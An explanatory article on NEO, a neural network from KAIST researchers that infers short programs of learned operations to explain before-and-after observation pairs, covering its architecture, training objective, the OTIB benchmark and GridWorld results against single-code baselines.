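# NEO, the KAIST algorithm that learns reusable rules from before-and-after observations

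## What did the KAIST researchers announce?

In 2026, five researchers at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology in Daejeon, presented NEO, short for Neural Theorizer, a neural network that accounts for changes in a scene. Given one observation from before a change and one from after it, NEO produces a short sequence of operations that turns the first into the second. It learns these operations during training from a large collection of before-and-after examples, without being given a list of possible operations or told which of them produced a particular change. The researchers presented this as an alternative to the usual way AI systems learn about their surroundings, which is by predicting what comes next.

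The five researchers are Doojin Baek, Gyubin Lee, Junyeob Baek, Hosung Lee and Sungjin Ahn. Doojin Baek and Gyubin Lee contributed equally. Ahn is an associate professor in KAIST's School of Computing, holds a joint appointment at New York University and directs the Machine Learning and Mind Lab. The announcement is based on one paper, *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which defines a learning problem, proposes NEO as a network that can solve it, and compares NEO with simpler models on a new benchmark.

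On 1 May 2026 the Machine Learning and Mind Lab reported that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, had accepted two of the lab's papers, one for an oral presentation. The full text of the NEO paper appeared as a preprint the same month. ICML met in Seoul from 6 to 11 July and lists the paper as an oral, which means it was presented in a talk as well as on a poster. On an early version of the project page, Baek and colleagues instead called it a "spotlight", a level they said 536 of 23,918 submissions reached. Either label reflects the reviewers' judgement, which is some evidence of quality but doesn't replace having another group repeat the experiments. Press coverage came in August, and the conference volume, *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026), appeared in the series Proceedings of Machine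 Learning Research on 29 September.

The model has appeared under two names. ICML's website has two entries for *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*. The abstract in the older entry calls the model the "Neural Language-of-Thought Programmer", and the later entry calls it the Neural Theorizer. Both abstracts describe a network that infers hidden programs and runs them, so only the name appears to have changed. The phrase "language of thought" goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who proposed in 1975 that thinking takes place in an inner language of symbols.

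### Predicting a change and explaining it

The researchers contrasted NEO with world models, which are networks trained to predict the next state of an environment from its present state and, usually, an action taken in it. Robots and game-playing programs use these models to try out a plan before acting on it. Bae (2026) notes in *Beyond Video World Models* that most people now associate the term with systems that generate video or playable environments in response to a user's actions, though historically it covered a much broader class of models.

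Baek and colleagues object to the training goal that these systems share. A network can predict well by storing large, tangled transformations that happen to fit its examples, and the goal never requires it to break them into parts. Such a network will do well while new situations resemble the old ones, but it may fail when familiar elements appear in a new combination. The argument concerns only what prediction requires, so some predictive networks may still discover reusable rules, and only experiments can show how often they do.

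The researchers base their alternative on developmental psychology, particularly the view that infants, like small scientists, form and revise theories of how things work well before they learn to speak. They call the corresponding machine-learning problem "Learning-to-Theorize" and a model built for it a "world theory model". The model infers a program in each case, and the researchers use "program" and "theory" interchangeably.

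### Observation pairs, primitives and programs

NEO learns from pairs of observations, each with a scene before a change, written x, and the scene after it, written y. According to Baek and colleagues' project page, the pairs come without names for the operations, verbal descriptions or intermediate stages, and they are not grouped by shared rule. Such pairs are easy to collect because two frames from a video would do, even if the time between them is unknown.

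A primitive is one elementary operation, such as "move left" or "rotate by 90 degrees". In mathematical terms it is a function that takes one scene and returns another. A program is an ordered sequence of primitives, and to run it is to apply them one after the other, each to the result of the one before. For a program of three primitives with the functions f₁, f₂ and f₃, this gives

y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))).

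One of the researchers' test domains is multiplication. Suppose x is 7 and y is 70. One program that explains the pair is "times 2, then times 5", which produces 14 as an intermediate result. The learner receives the 7 and the 70 but never the 14, and it starts without a doubling operation. Once learned, the program also works for other numbers, turning 3 into 30 and 11 into 110.

NEO applies its primitives to a list of numbers called the latent state, rather than to the scene itself. An encoder, the part of the network that reads an observation, turns the scene into this list, and a decoder turns such a list back into a scene. Many networks that handle images use similar numerical summaries. The Live Science article *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?* describes how a network forms them as it learns from image data, in a mathematical space called its latent space.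 Each of NEO's primitives changes the latent state a little, and the decoder can show the result after any step, so a person can inspect the whole route from x to y. Baek and colleagues used an encoder and decoder they had already trained, which kept the set-up simple and stable.

### "Left-and-down" as one unit or as two rules

The paper opens with an illustrated example that has shaped most later descriptions of NEO. In the example, four operations can be applied to an object: Rotate, Left, Down and Paint. Hidden programs made up of these operations produce the training pairs. In some pairs, the object ends up further left and further down, but the learner is given only the start and end states, so the pair doesn't show that two operations were involved.

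A network can handle all of those pairs by storing a single operation, "left-and-down". This is a composite, meaning several operations stored as one indivisible unit. The composite gives the right answer as long as the test examples repeat combinations from training, so a high score on those examples doesn't show whether the network has stored the composite or learned Left and Down separately.

The difference appears when a learner faces a sequence absent from training, which in the drawing is Down-Paint-Rotate. A learner that has the four separate rules can explain it by putting three of them in order. A learner whose only downward movement is "left-and-down" cannot, even though it practised downward movement in every one of those training pairs. It cannot move the object down without also moving it left, and it cannot undo the leftward move because Right is not among the four operations.

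Storing more composites does not scale well, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Four operations give 4 one-step programs, 16 two-step programs and 64 three-step programs, or 84 in all, and four-step programs bring the total to 340. A learner with four good primitives can at least express all of these. Some programs have the same effect (an object that moves left and then down ends up in the same place as if it had moved down and then left), so there are fewer distinct changes than programs. Still, because the number of programs grows so quickly, Baek and colleagues assume from the start that training will only ever cover a small part of what is possible.

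A learner can find evidence that "left-and-down" has two parts only by comparing many before-and-after pairs. If Left also appears with Paint, and Down with Rotate, a few shared rules can cover all of these cases, whereas composites require a separate entry for each. The researchers built their training sets so that this evidence is present in principle, even for primitives that never occur alone. The experiments were meant to test whether a network would use it.

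### What the experiments contained

In August 2026 the Polish technology site Spider's Web published *Algorytm nie zgaduje następnego ruchu. Buduje własne teorie* (roughly, "The algorithm doesn't guess the next move. It builds its own theories"), which described NEO as an algorithm that breaks changes down into motion, rotation and "change". In describing the most important test, the article gives the example of a model that has learned displacement, recolouring and rotation separately and should now combine them in a new sequence. A reader could easily conclude that the researchers had shown NEO scenes of objects moving, turning and changing colour, and that NEO had separated the three kinds of change.

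That mixture comes from the drawing. The paper's experiments dealt with three kinds of change separately. In the first domain, an object moves about a ten-by-ten grid, and the hidden primitives are up, down, left and right; nothing rotates or changes colour. In the second, hidden programs multiply whole numbers by 2, 3, 5 or 7. For the third, Baek and colleagues edited photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small colour images, using eight operations: brightness up or down, hue up or down, a horizontal or vertical flip, a rotation, and a mask.

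The photographs come closest to the drawing, since their operations include both rotation and a shift of hue, which is at least related to painting. But these are edits to a picture, and no object moves across it. None of the three domains required a network to separate movement from a change of colour, or to explain Down-Paint-Rotate. This affects how much one can conclude from the results. Each domain had only four or eight hidden operations, and in the grid and the arithmetic they were close variants of one another. Finding four directions of movement when nothing but movement ever happens is arguably easier than finding out that moving, turning and painting are separate things.

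The lay summary on ICML's page for *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* uses the example of an apple on a tree and then the same apple on the ground. It describes NEO as inferring a short "recipe" of basic operations that explains the difference. The apple only illustrates what an observation pair is, and the experiments included no falling objects or other physics.

The Spider's Web article does name all three types of task lower down, and it calls NEO a promising proof of concept, not a finished mind for a robot. It also raises its own concern that a pair of observations can fit several explanations equally well. If a cup has changed place on a table between two observations, someone may have pushed it, the table may have tilted, or the camera may have moved.

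Baek and colleagues concede much of this point. NEO's primitives get their meaning only from how well the decoded result matches the observed one, so they may not correspond to concepts a person would recognise or to the true causes of a change. The researchers call the work an "initial proof of concept" and name further restrictions. Their formulation assumes a fairly small set of distinct primitives and short programs, which limits its use where changes are continuous or unfold over many steps. It also assumes that a primitive applied to a given state always has the same result, and the network stops adding steps once its reconstruction is close enough to the target. Both choices may work poorly where observations are noisy, ambiguous or incomplete. All the experiments used controlled, synthetic benchmarks, in which the researchers had chosen the operations that NEO was to find.

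## How does NEO explain a change it has seen?

NEO starts without a set of operations or the sequences of them that turn x into y, so training has to produce both from the same before-and-after pairs. If it already had the operations, it would only need to search for a sequence that explains the change, and if it had the sequences, it could work out from the examples what each operation does.

### The formal problem

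Baek and colleagues write the set of primitives as {z₁, z₂, …, z_M}, where M is their number, and a program as τ (the Greek letter tau). The same primitive may occur in a program more than once. Running all the steps of a program amounts to applying a single function f_τ, with

y = f_τ(x).

The theory also allows programs that only make some results more probable than others. But the implemented network is deterministic, so a given program always has the same effect on a given scene.

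The learner receives only x and y for each training pair. It does not receive the programs, the functions, the number M, or any label showing which pairs came from the same program.

A one-off operation that turns x into y would trivially explain any single pair. It is harder to explain the whole training set with one small set of functions, so NEO has to infer a program for each pair while it learns the functions that all the programs share.

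### One pass through the network

NEO has five parts. The encoder and decoder translate between scenes and latent states. The codebook is a fixed-size list of learned symbols, each of which stands for one primitive and consists of a few numbers (16 in the grid and photograph experiments, 4 in the arithmetic). The theory programmer picks symbols from the codebook, and the executor applies them to latent states. For one observation pair, the steps are these:

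1. The encoder E turns both scenes into latent states, s₁ = E(x) for the starting scene and s_y = E(y) for the target.
2. The theory programmer takes the current state s_k and the target s_y and picks a symbol z_k.
3. The executor f takes the current state and the symbol and computes the next state, s_{k+1} = f(s_k, z_k).
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until NEO has applied K symbols, where K is a maximum that the researchers set in advance.
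5. The decoder D turns each state along the way back into a scene, ŷ_k = D(s_k).
6. A length rule compares these scenes with y and selects the point at which the program should end.
7. During training, the error at that point determines how the networks' internal weights change.

After every step, the theory programmer chooses the next symbol based on the current scene and the target scene, y. Baek and colleagues call the programmer a goal-conditioned policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions based on a goal. The executor never receives the target, so information about y can reach the final scene only through the symbols that the theory programmer picks.

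In GridWorld, a ten-by-ten grid, the training programs had up to three moves and K was 4. For the arithmetic, they had up to three multiplications and K was 3. For the photographs, they had up to two edits and K was also 3. Because the same executor handles every step, a user can raise K after training to let NEO build longer programs, but these are not guaranteed to be correct.

The length rule selects the state with the lowest weighted error,

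k* = the k that minimises λᵏ · ℓ(y, ŷ_k),

where ℓ measures how far a decoded scene is from y, and λ is the length weight. A λ above 1 makes longer programs count as worse, and a λ below 1 makes them count as better.

The published descriptions differ slightly on how NEO chooses its program after training. In the NEO paper's main text, NEO stops as soon as the error falls below a preset threshold. In the paper's pseudocode, it runs all K steps and then applies the length rule. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group that introduces a harder benchmark, describes a third procedure, in which NEO takes the shortest opening stretch of the program that reproduces y exactly and uses the length rule only if no stretch does. All three procedures give the same program when exactly one state on the route matches the target.

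The networks are small by current standards. A state has 32 numbers in GridWorld and 256 for a photograph. Training took about 98 minutes for GridWorld on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and about 13.5 hours for the photographs on the newer RTX 4090, not counting the preparation of the encoder and decoder. Because NEO applies its symbols one after another, each training step took between 1.5 and about 3 times as long as for comparison models that handle the whole change at once.

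### A worked example: left, then down

Suppose a GridWorld object fills one cell, in row 3, column 6 of the first scene and row 4, column 5 of the second, counting rows from the top. Suppose also that NEO has six symbols after training. Symbol 5 moves an object left, symbol 2 moves it down and symbol 1 moves it right. These numbers and the errors below are invented.

The theory programmer picks symbol 5 based on the two encoded scenes. The executor applies it, and the decoder shows the object in row 3, column 5. This intermediate scene was in neither observation. The theory programmer then compares the new state with the target and picks symbol 2, which moves the object to its target position in row 4, column 5.

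The researchers gave NEO no special symbol for "stop", so with K at 4 the theory programmer picks two more symbols. Say it picks 5, which moves the object too far left, and then 1, which brings it back. With λ set at 1.05 for the sake of the example, the length rule has these candidates:

| State | Symbols so far | Object's position | Error | Error × 1.05ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | none | row 3, column 6 | 0.80 | 0.840 |
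| s₂ | 5 | row 3, column 5 | 0.80 | 0.882 |
| s₃ | 5, 2 | row 4, column 5 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| s₄ | 5, 2, 5 | row 4, column 4 | 0.80 | 0.972 |
| s₅ | 5, 2, 5, 1 | row 4, column 5 | 0.01 | 0.013 |

Both s₃ and s₅ decode to the right scene, and the weight tips the choice towards the shorter program, "5, 2". (With λ below 1, the four-symbol program would have won.)

The first move doesn't reduce the error, because a decoder's picture with the object in the wrong cell differs from the target by the same amount whether the object is one move away or two. NEO therefore can't find the program by choosing whichever step makes the picture look more like y. The theory programmer has to learn from many training pairs that "left" is a useful first move when the target lies down and to the left.

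NEO no longer needs the theory programmer to apply the program to another object. If a new scene has an object in row 8, column 9, the encoder produces the scene's latent state, the executor applies symbol 5 and then symbol 2, and the decoder shows the object first in row 8, column 8 and then in row 9, column 8. The program contains no coordinates, so it works wherever the executor has learned to carry out the two moves correctly.

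The program "2, 5" would explain the original pair just as well, with an intermediate scene in which the object is in row 4, column 6. The object may therefore not have passed through the intermediate scene that NEO displays.

### How NEO turns a list of numbers into a symbol

The theory programmer is a neural network, so its raw output is a list of continuous numbers, whereas a program needs a definite choice from the codebook. NEO bridges the gap with vector quantisation, which replaces a list of numbers with the nearest entry in a fixed list. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built the method into a network that learns to represent images and speech by discrete symbols. If v is the raw output and e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries in the codebook, the network picks

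the e_j for which the distance ‖v − e_j‖ is smallest.

For instance, if each symbol had two numbers, an output of (0.9, 0.2) would be much closer to a symbol at (1, 0) than to one at (0, 1). NEO would therefore pass (1, 0) to the executor and discard the small difference. This is deliberate, because it stops the theory programmer from sending the executor a slightly different instruction for every training pair.

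Snapping v to the nearest symbol also makes training harder. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight would alter the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. A tiny change in v usually leaves the nearest symbol the same, so the error doesn't change and the calculation doesn't show how to adjust the weights. Van den Oord and colleagues solve this by copying the gradient at the chosen symbol back to v, as if the snapping had never happened. This is reasonable because v and the symbol are lists of the same length, and a change in a direction that would improve one will probably improve the other.

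The copied gradient trains the theory programmer but doesn't move the symbols themselves. Two further penalties keep the outputs and symbols together:

L_VQ = ‖sg[v] − e‖² + β‖v − sg[e]‖².

Here e is the chosen symbol, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term, the codebook loss, pulls the symbol towards the outputs that select it. The second, the commitment loss, pulls those outputs towards the symbol. NEO uses β = 0.25, as did van den Oord and colleagues, who found that their results hardly varied for β between 0.1 and 2.0. The settings for NEO's arithmetic experiment also list a running average, a common replacement for the codebook loss. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, this method places each symbol at the centre of the outputs assigned to it.

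NEO uses the method only to make the choice of operation discrete, and leaves its scenes as continuous numbers. Van den Oord and colleagues, who introduced the method, used it to turn the observations themselves into symbols, compressing a 128-by-128-pixel photograph into a 32-by-32 array of symbols from a list of 512.

During training, the theory programmer in NEO's pseudocode samples a symbol, so it doesn't always choose the nearest one. The researchers controlled the randomness with a "temperature" that started at 0.3 and fell to 0.1 in GridWorld and 0.05 in the arithmetic. Higher temperatures make more distant symbols more likely to be chosen, so NEO can try some alternatives early on. In an ordinary test, the theory programmer always chooses the nearest symbol. A separate procedure samples many programs for the same pair.

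### How symbols acquire a meaning

Before training, symbol 5 is a short list of numbers with no assigned meaning such as "left", and the executor doesn't yet do anything useful with it. Training adjusts the executor so that symbol 5 has a more useful effect on the pairs for which the theory programmer picked it. It also adjusts the theory programmer to pick symbol 5 for pairs where the symbol's current effect helps. If these adjustments reinforce each other over many pairs, the symbol settles into a stable use.

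A symbol's meaning is only what the executor does to a latent state when it receives that symbol. In another training run, symbol 5 might move objects down or do nothing useful. The numbering is arbitrary, so a program from one trained copy of NEO would need translating before another copy could run it.

A person can still work out what a symbol does. Baek and colleagues applied each symbol to test scenes and counted how often the result matched that of each operation they had used to generate the data. This comparison gives the symbols names people can understand and plays no part in training.

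Since a learner wouldn't know how many primitives exist, the researchers treat the codebook's size as a setting. They gave NEO 6 symbols for the four movements in the main GridWorld experiment, 16 for the four multiplications and 16 for the eight photograph edits. The spare symbols may go unused, duplicate others or take on composites such as "left-and-down". The architecture lets NEO learn separate operations and share them across all pairs, but it doesn't force each symbol to stand for exactly one operation.

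### What training tries to maximise

The theory behind NEO starts from a probability, p(y | x), which is how likely the network considers the actual second scene to be, given the first. Training should make this as high as possible. Since many programs could lead from x to y, the exact value is a sum over all of them. With deterministic execution, it is

p(y | x) = Σ_τ p(τ | x) · p(y | x, τ).

The first factor is the probability of a program before y is known, and the second is how well that program accounts for y. The sum soon has an unwieldy number of terms. Six symbols and four steps give 1,296 sequences, and sixteen symbols and six steps give about 16.8 million. The sum must be computed for every pair at every update, even though nearly all of these sequences do not lead to y.

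NEO handles this with variational inference, which estimates the likely hidden explanations instead of summing over all of them. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes two networks, one that models how hidden causes produce the data and another that infers the causes from the data. The inference network is trained on the whole data set, so it can then process each example in a single calculation instead of a separate search. In NEO, the theory programmer does the inference, and the executor and decoder model how the data is produced.

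If q(τ | x, y) is the probability with which the theory programmer proposes a program, the following inequality holds:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, τ)] − KL(q(τ | x, y) ‖ p(τ | x)).

The right-hand side, called the "evidence lower bound", is a guaranteed minimum for the quantity on the left, so a network that raises it raises that minimum. The first term is an average over the proposed programs and is high when they reproduce y well. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It penalises programs that look plausible only once y is known.

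NEO's training leaves out the second term, the divergence. In the original vector-quantised network, van den Oord and colleagues assumed that all symbols were equally likely in advance and that the network picked one with certainty. Under those assumptions, the divergence is always the logarithm of the number of symbols, and a constant doesn't affect training. As *Generative Models* notes, only the reconstruction, codebook and commitment losses remain. NEO's sampling makes its choices less than certain, so the argument holds only approximately, but the approximation improves as the temperature falls.

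What NEO minimises in practice is

L = ℓ(y, ŷ) + w₁ · L_VQ + w₂ · L_state,

where ŷ is the scene at the length that the rule selected, w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights, and L_state is the state-grounding loss. GridWorld used weights of 1.0 and 0.1, the arithmetic 1.0 and 0.5, and the photographs 0.5 and 0.1. In the example with the object, the reconstruction error comes from s₃ alone. The two surplus moves after it don't count, so NEO has no reason to learn to stay put once it has reached the target.

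### Keeping the intermediate scenes valid

The reconstruction error depends only on the program's final scene. Without a further constraint, the state after the first symbol could be any list of numbers, as long as the second symbol turned it into the right result. Neither symbol would then mean much on its own.

State grounding is a penalty against such states:

L_state = Σ_k ‖s_k − sg[E(D(s_k))]‖².

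To compute the penalty, NEO decodes each state into a scene and encodes that scene again. If the state represents a proper scene, the re-encoded state is nearly the same as the original and the penalty is small. If it doesn't, the decoder produces the closest scene it can, the re-encoded state differs from the original, and the penalty grows. The stop-gradient prevents training from reducing the penalty by moving the re-encoded state towards a bad one, so training has to change the executor to produce states that represent proper scenes.

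In the worked example, the state after symbol 5 should therefore be very close to the state the encoder would produce from a real grid with an object in row 3, column 5. If so, symbol 2 can act on it as it would on any other starting scene. This allows a symbol to be reused in different positions in a program. Training failed completely when the researchers removed the penalty.

A penalty encourages a result without guaranteeing it, and the later benchmark, BabyTheorist, provided some counterexamples. Its coloured shapes vary in size and move by their own width or height. Baek and colleagues identified three tasks in which NEO rotated an object correctly but then moved it 3, 3 and 4 cells instead of 4, 5 and 5. When they decoded the rotated scene, encoded it again and applied the same symbol, all three movements were correct. In three other tasks, this procedure made correct results wrong.

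These cases show that two latent states can decode to the same picture yet respond differently to the same symbol. The latent state can carry information that the picture doesn't show, perhaps including the object's width before the rotation, and a user who inspects only the decoded scenes would miss it. The researchers chose the cases by hand, so their number doesn't indicate how often the problem occurs.

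### What the encoder learned beforehand

The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce single observations. For GridWorld, this pretraining used 2,000,000 single grids, twenty times the number of observation pairs in the main training set. For the arithmetic, it used 40,000 four-digit numbers taken from pairs, but ignored which numbers were paired.

For the photographs, the researchers pretrained the encoder and decoder on 1,740,000 single images, half of which had already been edited with programs of one or two operations. This training therefore included brightened, flipped and partly masked photographs before NEO learned any edits. The data didn't indicate which edit produced an image or which original it came from, so pretraining didn't reveal the operations directly. It did produce a latent space that can represent the results of those operations, and state grounding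 relies on such a space to recognise a valid intermediate scene.

NEO uses a pretrained encoder and decoder, so it doesn't learn from before-and-after pairs alone. Neither the pretraining nor the later training used labels, but in the photograph experiment the pretraining data were well matched to the task. Training NEO on film of a kitchen would first require an encoder that represents kitchens well, including the halfway scenes that the film may never show. The pretraining can't account for NEO's advantage over the comparison models, however, because Baek and colleagues gave all the models in each domain the same pretrained encoder and decoder.

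### Why NEO needs the second scene

The theory programmer picks each symbol by comparing the current state with the target, y, so it needs y to make its choices. NEO can therefore explain a change only after it has happened, and it can't forecast the next scene from a single one.

NEO's executor does make predictions. Given a state and a symbol, it computes the next state, much as a conventional world model predicts the result of an action. But NEO lacks a trained way to choose the symbol from the present scene alone. Its formal theory includes a component for this, the term p(τ | x), which gives the probability of each program before y is known, but the simplified training objective drops the only term that would have trained it. van den Oord and colleagues faced a similar problem when they wanted their network to generate new images, so they trained a separate model of which symbols tend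 to occur together. Forecasting with NEO would require a comparable addition.

A user can still get a conditional forecast. If an object moved right between two frames, NEO can infer the program for "right" and run it again on the second frame. This correctly predicts the third frame if the object keeps moving the same way. The user has to assume that it will, because NEO has learned nothing about when a movement continues, stops or turns into another.

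The same separation between choosing and executing lets a user ask what would have happened otherwise. Baek and colleagues call this intervention. The user overrides a symbol that the theory programmer picked, and the executor continues from there. In the worked example, replacing symbol 2 with a symbol for "up" would send the object to row 2, column 5 instead of row 4, column 5. The user should also leave the rest of the program unchanged. If the theory programmer chose the later symbols, it would still choose them to reach the original y and might move the object back.

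Such an experiment is limited by the operations NEO has learned. If one symbol stood for "left-and-down", a user couldn't replace the downward movement and keep the leftward one. Even if each symbol stood for a single operation, the simulated outcome would depend on the executor's version of that operation. In GridWorld, anyone can check that version against the known rules of the grid. If the true mechanism of a change were unknown, NEO's alternative outcome would be a hypothesis that still needed testing.

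## How can a test tell a rule from a memorised answer?

NEO can run a finished program on a new scene, so the researchers could check whether the program contains a rule. They made this check into a test, the Observation-to-Theory Induction Benchmark (OTIB), and used it for the grid, the arithmetic and the photographs. The test has to catch two kinds of memorisation. A model can store the answer to a single example, such as the cell where an object ended up. It can also store a combined change, such as "left-and-down", that works on any scene but has no separate parts.

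### Running a program on a second scene

A test case in OTIB has two observation pairs, and the same hidden program produced both. The model infers a program from the support pair, (x₁, y₁), then runs it on the starting scenes of both pairs. If τ̂ is the inferred program, this gives

ŷ₁ = f_τ̂(x₁) and ŷ₂ = f_τ̂(x₂).

Self-explainability measures how well ŷ₁ matches y₁, and transferability measures how well ŷ₂ matches y₂, the second scene of the query pair. The researchers use y₂ only to score the prediction and never give it to the model. In GridWorld, they count a predicted grid as correct only if every cell is right, so a score of 0.9 means 90% of the predicted grids match exactly.

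Suppose the hidden program is "up, right". In the support pair, an object moves from row 5, column 3 to row 4, column 4. In the query pair, an object starts in row 8, column 6. A model that has inferred "up, right" correctly moves the query object to row 7, column 7. A model that has stored "row 4, column 4" reproduces the support pair just as well, but it wrongly puts the query object in row 4, column 4. The stored answer fails whenever the two objects start in different cells, because the program shifts both by the same amount.

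Models can store the answer in this way because they read y₁ before they describe the change. Baek and colleagues state in the BabyTheorist paper that a model can pass the self-explainability test by memorising, but not the transferability test. The transferability test rules out stored answers, but a model can still pass it by storing composites. For example, a model with a symbol for "left-and-down" can infer it from one scene and apply it correctly to any other, as long as the hidden program was "left, down". OTIB therefore also needs changes that never occurred in training.

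### Choosing which changes to leave out

The researchers took their method from an older benchmark that Ahn had helped to create. In *Imagine the Unseen World*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks could predict what happens to objects with unfamiliar combinations of colour, shape and size. With four of each, there are 64 possible objects. Training always included a small core of combinations in which every colour, shape and size occurred at least once. Kim and colleagues reserved 20% of the other combinations for testing, then added a share α (0.6, 0.4 or 0.2) of the rest to the training set. A lower α makes the task harder because the network trains on the same colours, shapes and sizes but in fewer combinations.

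In OTIB, programs are combinations of operations. The training set always includes a few programs that the researchers call anchors, along with a share α of the other short programs. The remaining short programs are used to test compositional generalisation, meaning success on combinations absent from training. Baek and colleagues used α values of 0.33, 0.66 and 1.00. At 1.00, every short program is in the training set, so there are no new combinations to test.

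The anchors ensure that each operation appears somewhere in training, but it may appear only as part of a longer program. A model then has to learn what the operation does from changes that other operations also helped produce.

Kim and colleagues kept the same test combinations at every α, whereas OTIB tests models on the programs left out of the training set. OTIB's test therefore has fewer programs at α = 0.66 than at 0.33. If a model scores higher at 0.66, it may have learned more from the larger training set, or the remaining programs may be easier.

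Each domain has two further test sets. One applies programs from training to new scenes, to show whether a model has learned what it practised. The other uses programs longer than any in training, to measure length generalisation. In GridWorld, these long programs have four to eight steps, and the researchers raised NEO's maximum from four steps to ten for this test.

### Three models with one code per change

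The researchers compared NEO with three single-code baselines, models that represent a whole change by one symbol or one vector. These baselines imitate published systems that infer unlabelled actions or programs from examples. The GridWorld versions use the same pretrained encoder and decoder as NEO, the same types of network for inferring and applying a change, and the same state size.

The one-symbol model reads both scenes of a pair and picks one symbol from a codebook, using the same vector quantisation as NEO. A second network applies that symbol to the starting scene in a single step. The model is close to NEO with a maximum program length of one. In GridWorld its codebook has 36 symbols, compared with NEO's 6, so it has room for many complete changes.

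The continuous-vector model describes the change by 16 numbers that can take any value. Its training maximises

E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − β · KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ N(0, I)),

where z is the vector, q is the distribution that the model infers for it, and N(0, I) is a standard bell-curve distribution in each of the 16 dimensions. The first term rewards an accurate second scene. The second is a penalty that grows as the vector carries more information about the particular pair, and β sets its strength.

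The third baseline starts from the same continuous vector and refines it during the test. It calculates how a small change to the vector would improve the reconstruction of the support pair, adjusts the vector in that direction, and repeats this. In symbols, each adjustment is

z_new = z + η · ∇_z log p(y₁ | x₁, z),

with η setting the size of the step. GridWorld used five such adjustments. This baseline addresses the objection that the continuous vector might do badly only because the model has to produce it in one go. The refinement uses the support pair alone, so nothing in it checks whether the vector would also work on the query scene.

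### Eleven moves in training and thirteen in the test

Many of the 84 possible programs of one to three steps have the same effect as another, and some, such as "left, right", end where they began. Excluding those that end where they began, the programs produce only 24 distinct net moves: 4 that need one step, 8 that need two and 12 that need three.

The anchors are three steps up, three down, three left and three right. At α = 0.33, the researchers sampled 7 of the other 20 moves for training, which left 13 for the test. With U, D, L and R for the four directions, the split is:

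| Steps | In training | Held out for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | D, L, R |
| 2 | DD, LU, DL, DR | UU, LL, RR, RU |
| 3 | UUU, DDD, LLL, RRR, DDL, DRR | LUU, LLU, RUU, RRU, DLL, DDR |

The paper's list of held-out moves has RRL in place of LUU, probably a misprint, since "right, right, left" is just a move to the right, which is already on the list. Training covers 11 of the 24 moves (46%), more than an α of 0.33 suggests, because the anchors are added to the sampled moves.

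"Up" is the only operation that ever occurs alone. The training pairs never contain an object that moves just one cell down, left or right. Still, they contain enough information to work out these three operations by subtraction:

- "left-up" less "up" gives "left";
- "down-left" less "left" gives "down";
- "down-right" less "down" gives "right".

There are other ways to get the same result. "Three down" minus "two down" also gives "down", and a third of "three left" is "left". Baek and colleagues point out that the anchors span the range of short moves, so a model could in theory interpolate the moves between them. For example, a shift of one cell to the left lies between leaving an object in place and moving it three cells left. GridWorld is therefore a fairly easy test of decomposition.

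NEO does these subtractions implicitly, through training. When it applies its symbol for "up" to a "left-up" pair, the object is still one cell from its target, and training can reduce the error by making another symbol move the object one cell left. If that symbol also helps with "down-left" and "three left", all three kinds of pair train it to make the same move.

### GridWorld results

The researchers trained each model on 100,000 pairs, repeated the training three times with different random starting points, and averaged the scores. The averages at α = 0.33 follow, where "explains" stands for self-explainability and "transfers" for transferability.

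| Model | Trained moves: explains | Trained moves: transfers | New combinations: explains | New combinations: transfers | Longer programs: explains | Longer programs: transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Continuous vector | 0.975 | 0.001 | 0.431 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| Refined vector | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.000 | 0.209 | 0.000 |
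| NEO | 0.914 | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.853 | 0.845 |

NEO transferred 93.3% of the new combinations and 84.5% of the longer programs, while all three baselines scored 0.0% on both. In every test set, NEO's scores on the support pair and the query scene are almost equal, so when it finds a program that reproduces the support pair, that program nearly always works on the query scene too.

The one-symbol model did better than NEO on trained moves, with a transfer score of 0.983 against 0.911. It needs only one correct choice per change, whereas NEO may need three in a row, so some loss is natural when NEO works in smaller steps. NEO scored slightly higher on new combinations than on trained moves, possibly because these held-out moves are a little shorter, averaging 2.2 steps against 2.5 for the trained ones.

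A rough calculation suggests that NEO makes errors at about the same rate per step whether or not a program is longer than those in training. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, a program of 2.2 steps would be correct 93% of the time and one of six steps 83% of the time. NEO's actual scores were 93.3% and, for programs of four to eight steps, 84.5%.

With two-thirds of the other short moves in training (α = 0.66), NEO's transfer score rose to 0.963 on new combinations and 0.927 on longer programs. With all of them, it scored 0.898 on longer programs, so training on more of the moves did not steadily improve the score. NEO-S, the variant that samples many candidate programs, scored higher than NEO at every α.

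### A correct picture from a useless explanation

The continuous vector reconstructed 43.1% of the new combinations in the support pairs but did not transfer any of them elsewhere. Refinement raised reconstruction to 72.6% but left transfer at zero. Someone who saw only the reconstructions could wrongly conclude that the refined vector handles most unfamiliar changes.

The gap between the scores is larger at α = 0.66. The continuous vector explained 92.9% of the new combinations, close to NEO's 96.4%, but again transferred none. More varied training had made it much better at describing unfamiliar results, but the descriptions were no more reusable.

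Novelty explains little of this failure, because the continuous vector reproduced 97.5% of the trained moves but transferred only 0.1% of them. Baek and colleagues write on the project page that the single-code baselines transfer well on trained programs in GridWorld. That is true of the one-symbol model but not of the two vector models.

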